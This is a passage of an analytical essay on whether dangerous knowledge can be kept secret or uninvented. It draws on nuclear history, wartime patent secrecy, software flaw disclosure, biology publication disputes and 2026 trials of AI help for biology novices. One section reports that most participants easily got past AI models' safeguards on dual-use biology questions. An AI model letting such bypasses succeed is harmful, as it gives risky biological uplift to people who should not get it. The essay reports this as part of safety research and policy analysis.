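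The test results fit their argument less well. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that all the foreign programmes they covered, up to the early 1990s, seem to have succeeded in their first tests. If designers could acquire the necessary judgement only from earlier tests, some of those first bombs should have failed. The early failures they describe came from Livermore, whose first two bombs fizzled in 1953. Livermore could consult the Los Alamos records, but it had chosen to try something new. With a large enough staff, the foreign programmes seem to have learned enough from careful experiments, without a nuclear explosion, to build a first bomb that worked.

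Hydrogen bombs spread faster than atomic bombs. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, Mike. Britain took five years and China three. The Soviet Union took four years if its intermediate bomb of 1953 counts, and six otherwise. Only France, at eight years, took longer than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter less for the second step than for the first. Another reason could be that each country already had an experienced weapons laboratory by then. Either way, uninventing nuclear weapons would require losing the atomic bomb, because a country that kept its atomic bomb designers could probably recover the hydrogen bomb fairly quickly.

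Another reply is that later countries could buy what the first ones had to make by hand. Computers as fast as those of the American laboratories in the early 1970s were cheap by the 1990s. Iraq tried this route from the mid-1970s. It bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western firms, searched the literature thoroughly and obtained relevant computer programs, but it still had no bomb when inspectors arrived in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a lack of skilled people. But an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled the reactor that was probably meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, so this case does not isolate the effect of skill either.

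Most of these governments wanted a modern arsenal and may have done far more work than one crude bomb requires. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, the weapon designer whose interview appeared earlier, argued that a small group with stolen material could make such a bomb from ordinary equipment. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which said the group would need people with direct experience in several trades. Nobody is known to have tried, so whether a small group could do it remains an open question.

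### What each demonstration added

The same history shows that knowledge of feasibility comes in degrees. Hiroshima proved that the richest country in the world could build a bomb. Many people in France still thought that only a superpower could build one, until the British test of 1952 undermined that belief. The French government committed itself to a programme in 1954. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child seeing an older sibling ride a bicycle. Watching does not teach the child to ride, but it makes the child less likely to conclude after a few falls that riding is impossible.

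Later demonstrations could therefore bring in new rivals long after everyone knew the bomb worked. In the model above, Hiroshima made a country more confident that a bomb was possible, and the British and Chinese tests made it more confident that it could build one itself.

A demonstration also shows rivals what they can leave out. The Manhattan Project had pursued two materials and two designs in case one failed. Once others knew that both had worked, they could choose one. The Soviet Union concentrated on plutonium at first, with much less fear that it had chosen the wrong method. This saved money, even though the Soviets still had to work out the details afresh.

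For MacKenzie and Spinardi, one of the main limits on uninventing nuclear weapons is that people would still know they can be built. Another is that people who run nuclear reactors, or shape explosives for mining and armour-piercing weapons, know much of what a bomb programme needs. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore think that uninvention would also require control of plutonium and enriched uranium, and governments that no longer wanted the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further, treating disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, in which the loss of tacit knowledge is only one part.

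### Two trials of AI help for beginners

If the need for skill helps protect an invention from being copied, anything that makes the skill easier to acquire weakens that protection. In 2026 two groups of researchers published studies of whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make skills in biology easier for beginners to acquire.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading AI models, which ran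 without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

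So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results slightly favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of its members succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which they added after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

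Biologists usually learn in person how to keep cells alive and uncontaminated, so the researchers had expected beginners to struggle. Yet 55% of those without AI taught themselves within eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Evidently, people can learn some skills from video that experts regard as tacit.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without scientific training answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and most of them did a single longer coding task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

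Here AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 28%, beginners without it 5%, and experts without it 22%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. About 90% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

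Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Their ranges overlap only slightly, since the upper end of the laboratory trial's range for its main outcome corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 3 and the computer study's range runs from 2.6 to 6.9. The tasks also differ in ways that would produce such a gap. A beginner taking a written test only has to pass on the model's correct answer, while a beginner in a laboratory has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and may not notice when they are wrong. The models often gave the laboratory participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

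Another possible explanation is that AI mainly supplied explicit knowledge that a patient person could find anyway. In the computer study, AI brought no gain on a long virology problem for which every participant had received the key published paper (53% with AI, 58% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped. Some omissions and refusals also affected that task, so the result is weak evidence. But it fits the laboratory trial, where participants had weeks to find good sources themselves.

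Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so neither measures what current models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and more skilled users might have gained more. However, the study left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper may itself be an attention hazard, because it tells people with bad intentions that AI can stand in for expertise. They argue that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from those who have to govern it, and that they published totals and implications without operational detail. Omitting that detail addresses data hazards, the usual subject of disputes over publishing biology experiments, but not an attention hazard, which comes from the headline finding.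 Their argument against concealment is more persuasive, since anyone curious can try a public chatbot in an afternoon, while developers and governments need measurements before they can justify stronger safeguards. Publishing the finding that safeguards rarely got in the way is the hardest to defend on these grounds, though it is also the finding that developers most need to know. Hong and colleagues at least had an outside board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approve publication, rather than making the decision themselves.

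### Destroying the object when the skill is gone

A government that destroys a bomb but keeps its designers and plutonium can build another whenever it likes. Destruction achieves more once the designers have retired without successors. Rivals would still know that a bomb is possible and might have the drawings, but the Soviet and British programmes had both and still took four and five years respectively. They spent part of that time making plutonium, so the delay would be shorter if a government destroyed its weapons but kept the material. It would be shorter still if a nuclear power industry survived.

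The delay is longest for inventions that need many trades and a large organisation. It would be much shorter for a technique like growing cells, which most beginners in the laboratory trial learned within weeks. The delay also takes a long time to develop, because skill disappears only as people leave the work. During the pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958, some senior designers left, and one who stayed recalled that younger designers came to trust their computer calculations more. This was a sign of decline after three years, but the laboratories could still design bombs.

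MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it slows a programme down. They hope that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice the effort before it succeeded. This is plausible for a bomb, which needs reactors or enrichment plants and hundreds of staff. A few people practising cell culture in a rented room would be much harder to find, so the same loss of skill would give other countries far less warning.

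## Statistical studies of secret patents and disclosed software flaws

There was only one race to build the first atomic bomb, so nobody can observe how it would have gone if Szilard's pact had held. Patents and software flaws are much smaller secrets, but there are thousands of them, and researchers can compare those that stay hidden for years with those that stay hidden for only a few weeks. The accidents that decide a single case, such as a well-placed spy or a stubborn colleague, mostly cancel out across thousands.

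People tend to hide their most important inventions, so secret inventions differ from public ones in more than their secrecy, and a large sample doesn't by itself correct for this. A good study needs something unrelated to the inventions' importance that changes how long they stay secret, as the end of a war can.

### Patents under secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The office then stopped examining the application, so the inventor got no patent. Later, anyone who broke an order risked a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. Nobody could appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the peak year, they covered more than half of the applications in radar and cryptography. On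 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. He identified about three-quarters of the orders using the archives of the agencies that had advised the office. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret longer.

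Reviewers had picked out the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with others would have misled Gross. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same kind and year. Gross therefore used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. The orders all ended on the same day, so an applicant from 1940 could spend five years under one, while an applicant from early 1945 might wait only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technology and checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. This method works if reviewers applied the same standards throughout the war, and Gross found little sign that the standards had changed.

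Long secrecy reduced later invention that built on a patent, at least for firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Relative to comparable patents, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one citation than their secret patents from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The pattern did not appear in patents that reviewers had considered but left public, or in firms' citations of their own patents, which secrecy would not have hindered.

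Most of these citations came from patent examiners looking for similar inventions. They show that somebody later invented something closely related, whether or not that person had read the patent. The printed record also begins in 1947, so it misses earlier follow-on work. Gross got similar results by tracking new technical words in the titles of later patents, a method that avoids that gap.

The loss appeared in patents filed three or four years later, then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented one generation of improvements without causing anyone to permanently forget the original inventions.

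Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. This test covers only one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

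The longest-lasting effect was on the firms themselves. Gross estimates that a firm with secrecy orders on all its wartime applications in a technology was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any, after allowing for what each had done before the war. The gap was still 25 points in 1956–60. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, it was 67 points in 1946–50. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross doubts this because, if they had, larger firms should have reacted more strongly than small ones.

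The national loss may have been modest, since the technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. But Gross could not measure the total loss because there was no similar group of technologies without orders to compare them with.

### What the orders kept from rivals

To test whether the orders kept technology out of public view, Gross listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He counted how often each stem appeared each year in the full text of other patents and in books Google had scanned. Before 1945, use of the words from secret patents followed the same trend as use of the others. In 1945 it jumped, and it remained higher until at least 1955. In the books, use of words from patents that reviewers had left public did not jump.

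This is good evidence that people published little about these subjects until the orders ended, but weaker evidence that the orders were the cause, because the government was also classifying its own research. Gross's summary of the study gives "fission" as one of the words from secret patents. Newspapers were explaining fission in 1939, as Joliot pointed out to Szilard, so a word can stay rare in print long after a rival's scientists have learned what it means.

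Gross did not observe what German or Japanese engineers knew. The National Bureau of Economic Research went beyond his evidence when it said, in a summary of an earlier version of his paper, that the orders "kept inventions out of enemy hands". An enemy could have stolen an invention, or developed it independently as both sides did with radar-jamming foil, without leaving a trace in American patents or books.

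Some orders probably protected nothing. Reviewers could lift an order if they learned that the enemy had comparable technology, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it, while one agency's recommendation was enough to impose it. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in effect. This is the veto problem described earlier, in which the most cautious member of a group decides for everyone.

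American inventors who depended on published work fell behind when it stopped appearing, and a foreign engineer trying to copy the technology without spies or a programme of his own presumably would have too. Secrecy therefore probably slowed weak rivals more than strong ones. It also slowed American inventors who might have improved the same technology or found a defence against it.

The research office's contractors were an exception, as Gross found no loss of follow-on invention from their patents. These contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. The finding fits the idea that a holder can hide an invention from the public and still let useful people work on it. However, the contractors also had a government customer to pay for further work, so permission to share may not explain the difference.

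### What a published exploit gives an attacker

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Programmers call a published exploit a proof of concept, and it is also one in the sense used here, because it demonstrates that the flaw can be used.

A published exploit proves that an attack works, as the news of Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb, but it also gives a rival the method and often working code, which costs nothing to copy. A notice that a flaw exists reveals less. A patch falls in between, because an attacker can study what the programmers changed.

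*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) distinguishes public exploit code, which makes attacks easier, from exploitation, which is an attack on a system without its owner's consent. Many published exploits never appear in attacks, and many attackers use unpublished code. Treating the two separately lets researchers test whether demonstrations lead to misuse.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

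An early study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. It tracked attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, each flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with one.

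Flaws with patches attracted the most attacks on average. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks spiked and then declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks at first, but they gradually increased again.

Publication can reduce attacks because it warns users as well as attackers. An attacker gains less from trying a flaw once many users have protected themselves. But the evidence on secret flaws is thin, since only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret at the start. The sample also came from a database of published flaws, so it excluded any that stayed secret permanently. Honeypots would also miss an attacker who had chosen a particular victim.

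In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched records of files on 11 million real computers for malicious files that used a known flaw and had appeared before its disclosure. The computers' owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. Attacks that use a flaw before its disclosure are called zero-day attacks, because defenders have had no days to prepare. Earlier researchers had often dated such attacks from the publication of exploit code, but Dumitras told eWeek that he and Bilge wanted to look at exploits in actual use.

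"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. In the most extreme case, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of about 100,000 after disclosure, The Register (2012) reported.

Disclosure clearly brought in attackers who had not known of these flaws or had not been able to use them. Harm probably increased much less than the number of attacks, because the count gives attempts on patched and unpatched computers equal weight. Before disclosure, a few attackers could use the flaw against victims who had no patch. Afterwards, many more attackers tried it, often against computers that had already been patched.

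How much the holder discloses also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. The timing may matter more to a defender than the total, because fewer computers have been patched when an attack comes early.

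The results of the three studies look inconsistent because they measured different things. Arora and his colleagues counted attempted attacks on a few decoys and tracked how the number changed after publication. Bilge and Dumitras selected flaws that attackers were already using, which are presumably among the most useful to other attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of disclosing a flaw, neither of which kept it secret. Together, the studies suggest that disclosure makes attacks happen sooner, with a large surge for some flaws and little effect on the total for many others.

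### How quickly attacks come now

Most flaws never become weapons, as far as anyone can tell. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until the end of October 2026. He divided them by who made the software:

| Makers of the software | Flaws published | Public exploit code | Seen in attacks | Share of attacked flaws already under attack when published | Median days from publication to first evidence of attack |
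|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 large American organisations | 9,246 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 57% | 0 |
| 26 large firms outside China | 5,287 | 2.5% | 1.4% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 3,906 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 25% | 175 |
| All others | 84,790 | 4.8% | 1.5% | 41% | 17 |

More than half of the attacked flaws in the first group, and about two-fifths of those in the largest group, were already under attack when they were disclosed, so disclosure cannot have caused the first attacks on them. The remaining attacks followed publication, often within weeks, and disclosure may well have prompted some of them. Mosk thinks the long interval for Chinese products mostly reflects slower detection.

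All such figures are seriously limited by the difficulty of detecting attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) uses public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. When the first recorded attack came after disclosure, the median interval was 298 days, far longer than Mosk's figures for most makers. But almost two-thirds of the attack dates were the dates on which a catalogue had listed the flaw, perhaps long after the first attack. The paper also cites a study by the security company Mandiant, which found an average of five days for 138 flaws disclosed in 2023. For planning a defence, days are the safer assumption, because the longer figure mostly reflects delays in record-keeping.

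In the study's first attempt, 40% of the attack dates were really the dates on which someone had published an exploit. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. Counting every proof of concept as misuse can therefore overstate the danger several times over.

Mosk also had a better test of whether more disclosures bring more attacks. In spring 2026 the 13 American organisations in the table gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had developed but withheld from the public, and used it to look for flaws in their own software. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, which had no access. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 other large firms.

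The number of their flaws that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. This contradicts a simple version of the argument for suppression, that every extra demonstration produces extra misuse. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws available. When they already have more flaws than they can use, another one adds little. The first demonstration in a field could have a much larger effect.

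Few flaws come under attack, so the test can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase. Three months is also a short time. But the added flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard score that forecasts how likely a flaw is to come under attack.

### How often others find the same flaw

Anyone who keeps a software flaw secret has to worry about how often others find the same flaw. Two well-known studies from 2017 give very different estimates of this rediscovery rate. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android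 phone system. They estimated that someone else independently found 15–20% of them within a year.

The two studies used different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart's came from a stockpile whose owners had little use for flaws that others could easily find. Herr and his colleagues used flaws reported to software makers, many of whom pay for such reports, so large numbers of people were searching the same code at the same time. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed anyone else who found the flaw and kept quiet. Their figure is therefore too low for a government worried about a rival's secret stockpile.

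If the yearly rate is q and stays constant, the share of flaws that nobody else has found after t years is (1 − q)^t:

| Yearly rediscovery rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

The lowest rate is close to that of the sparse field in the earlier model, where rivals arrived at a rate of 0.05 a year, and the highest is well below the crowded field's 0.5. A holder can reasonably hope to keep a flaw to itself for several years at 5.7%, but at 20% someone else is more likely than not to find it before the end of the fourth year.

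A constant rate of rediscovery is a poor assumption when some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half of them have a 30% chance of rediscovery each year and the other half have none. The overall rate in the first year is 15%, but it falls as the easier flaws are found. After ten years, 51% have not been rediscovered, compared with 20% in the table. Herr and his colleagues found that rediscoveries were similarly concentrated early in Android, where about a fifth of the flaws had a second finder within 90 days.

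Both estimates predate AI systems that can search code for flaws. Mosk's study gives only indirect evidence on whether AI has raised the rate. After the 13 organisations gained access to the new model, outside researchers who had previously worked only on their code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other makers' code outside China. One explanation is that the organisations were using AI to find flaws the outsiders would otherwise have found, which would mean the two groups' discoveries overlapped.

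The outsiders may instead have moved elsewhere because they expected more competition. Part of the decline may also continue a trend from before the model arrived. Reports from all outsiders to these organisations roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. More people searching the same code should lead to more rediscovery, and public AI tools may have helped them. But Mosk did not count duplicate finds, so he could not measure the change. If AI tripled the lowest rediscovery rate to about 17% a year, 39% of flaws would not be rediscovered within five years, instead of 75%.

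### Why patches favour disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a patch can remove a software flaw completely. An exploit for that flaw then fails on every patched computer, however many people have the exploit. Keeping the flaw secret leaves it unfixed. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) stress in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack somebody has found, so another person can still discover and use it.

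Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence. This objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. Openness also helps people who never used the faulty program, because other designers learn which mistakes to avoid.

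This does not mean that a finder should publish everything at once. In coordinated disclosure, a common practice, the finder warns the software's maker first and publishes after a delay that allows time for a patch, so the suppression is short and has a planned end.

The rediscovery figures show why a short delay is usually worthwhile. If the maker needs 90 days to write a patch, the chance that someone else finds the flaw in that time is about 1.4% at Ablon and Bogart's rate and about 20% for the Android flaws. The 20% chance is a real risk, but a much smaller one than disclosing the flaw at the start, which would inform every attacker. If the finder stayed silent for ten years, the chance would be 44% even at the lower rate, and the flaw would still be there.

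Without a deadline, software makers may take their time to fix a flaw. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work by Arora, Telang and others in which early disclosure led makers to release patches sooner. A related theoretical study found that a limited period of secrecy could push makers to act, and that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was best. The threat of publication speeds up the defence even before anything becomes public.

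Patching is slower than people who make this argument sometimes imply. Mosk examined flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. Before the new AI model arrived, the 13 organisations fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days, and other makers fixed 35%. Once a flaw was public, the groups that distribute the Linux operating system typically shipped a patch within a day. But many users install patches late, and Mosk could not observe when they installed them.

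Finding flaws faster could also overwhelm the people who repair them. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk estimates that the 13 organisations published only about 470 extra flaws a month. He found no sign that makers had become slower at fixing the flaws they disclosed, but that excludes flaws not yet disclosed. Someone else may rediscover any of these, and as the backlog grows, a 90-day delay matches the time a maker needs less closely.

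## Biology: published, redacted and unpublished experiments

Coordinated disclosure works fairly well for software because a patch can be ready within weeks. A vaccine or drug against a new virus may take years, so biologists often have to choose between withholding their work that long and publishing before anyone has a defence.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes three cases in which researchers and reviewers made different choices about publication. No misuse of the results is known, but that is little evidence of who chose well, because very few people both want to make a biological weapon and have the skill to do it. The cases provide better evidence of how each choice affected people working on defences.

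### Three decisions about publication

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published an experiment in which a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed about 30% of the people it infected, so the result suggested that somebody might make a smallpox virus that could overcome the human vaccine.

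The Australian government decided that publication was safer, mainly because another group might alter a contagious virus in a similar way without realising what could result. Critics replied that information about how to make smallpox worse could only endanger society. Other scientists at the same institution thought the outcome had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If the outcome was predictable, skilled virologists learned little from the paper that they could not have worked out themselves, which makes the experiment harder to justify but its publication less harmful.

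Some experts credit the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against an altered smallpox, and with prompting work on drugs. Publication therefore seems to have led to a defence that nobody had thought necessary. Lewis and colleagues would still require a stronger reason for publishing this result than for most others, because it could at worst lead to a catastrophe for civilisation and the paper gave a determined attacker much of the information needed.

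They also mention stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. If the stories are true, these researchers suppressed their findings so completely that nobody can compare their cases with the published ones. The famous disputes are all about results that somebody wanted to publish.

The second dispute began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the bird flu virus H5N1 contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Both wanted to know whether the virus, which rarely spreads from person to person, could evolve to do so easily. The American government, which had funded the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

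The board asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, which Lewis and colleagues describe as a recommendation against publication. The Dutch government tried to use its export controls, and influenza researchers paused this kind of work. After months of meetings the board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. The United States later began reviewing such projects before funding them.

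Opponents feared that the published sequences would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters wanted laboratories that monitor bird flu to know which mutations to look for. By 2018 the World Health Organization had recorded 860 confirmed human cases, 454 of them fatal. That is a fatality rate of 53%, although Lewis and colleagues give 58%. The recorded rate probably overstates the danger because doctors miss mild cases. The 1918 influenza, which killed at least 50 million people, had a fatality rate of about 2.5%.

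Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Publishing the mutations helps anyone who wants to cause a pandemic, while hiding them makes a natural pandemic harder to see coming. Redaction could have dealt with both dangers only if someone had given the missing details to the laboratories watching for those mutations. Fouchier had also already announced the result at a conference, so the board could withhold only the details needed to reproduce it, and far more people learned of the experiment from the dispute than from the conference.

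In the third case, a Californian team censored its own work. In 2013 it reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and believed that no existing antitoxin would neutralise it. The team asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because nobody had an antidote. Omitting the sequence withheld the data hazard, but the report still created an idea hazard by telling readers that an apparently untreatable poison existed.

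The team was wrong. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Their correction appeared in print in 2016. Until then, withholding the sequence had limited how many groups could work on a new treatment or check whether one was needed. Beren complains that secrecy protects mistaken beliefs about danger, and this case is a clear example. In a commentary on the correction, the microbiologist Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Outsiders cannot easily tell such motives from caution when one team controls the material.

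Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure might have been better here, because toxins are hard to spread to large numbers of people and the worst outcome would have been a new terrorist weapon, not a global disaster. But the other laboratories found the error after receiving the strain, so private sharing was enough to correct it. The case supports sharing sooner with competent outsiders more than publishing everything.

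Journals have rarely stopped a paper over security concerns. In 2003 the editors of 23 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, proposed an extra security review for potentially harmful work, and many other journals adopted the idea. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Bezuidenhout and Morrison, 2016) reports that these reviews had not led to a single rejection by 2016. Few dangerous papers may reach journals, or editors may be reluctant to refuse them. Journal review also comes after the team has produced the result, and often after it has talked about it. Lewis and colleagues would rather have researchers judge the danger before they begin.

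### Whether warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea

Some of these disputes drew attention to dangerous results that few people would otherwise have noticed. The best-known evidence that such attention can encourage an attacker is a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, who led al-Qaeda's military committee. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, *The Wall Street Journal* bought the computer containing the message from a looter in Kabul for $1,100, and American officials confirmed that the files were genuine. Writers often incorrectly call the message a captured document.

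In a message summarising a book about biological and chemical weapons, Zawahiri called such weapons extremely dangerous but admitted that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. Pita and Gunaratna (2009) quote the message at length in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* and suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Investigators allegedly found a photograph of him doing this in Afghanistan.

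Zawahiri's remark deserves some weight, because he had no obvious reason to flatter American officials, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna note that the organisation al-Qaeda set up in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons, several years before Cohen's broadcast. Western warnings may have turned an existing interest towards germs. The Tokyo attack and the warnings may both have contributed, since the attack gave Western officials a reason to worry in public.

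The message led Zawahiri and Atif to start a programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, and the group recruited Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani microbiologist. Rauf failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Sufaat was working in a laboratory in Kandahar when the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the person he approached refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

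Others think the programme got further. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, calls it sophisticated in a report published by the Belfer Center, and says al-Qaeda intended to cause mass casualties in the United States. According to the Deccan Herald, he believes the group had a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001 but had apparently not turned them into a weapon. Harmouch (2026) writes that the discoveries in Afghanistan showed that al-Qaeda's interest was more than theoretical. The accounts differ about the strains, but none describes al-Qaeda as having a usable weapon.

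Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment than al-Qaeda, and still acquired only a harmless strain of anthrax that vaccine makers use. Public attention to a weapon can therefore lead a group to start a programme without giving it much chance of success. The warnings Zawahiri remembered apparently attracted him by making the weapons sound easy to produce, which they were not. Officials could have described the threat without giving that impression.

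Renouncing a weapon can suggest to others that it is useful. Lewis and colleagues cite research on Japan, whose government took the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using biological weapons, as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed them and used them in the Second World War.

### Destroying the last smallpox virus

The dispute over smallpox is about whether to destroy the virus itself. The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks of the virus. In 1996 the Assembly set a date for destroying them, but it has repeatedly postponed destruction to allow research on vaccines, drugs and tests, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts.

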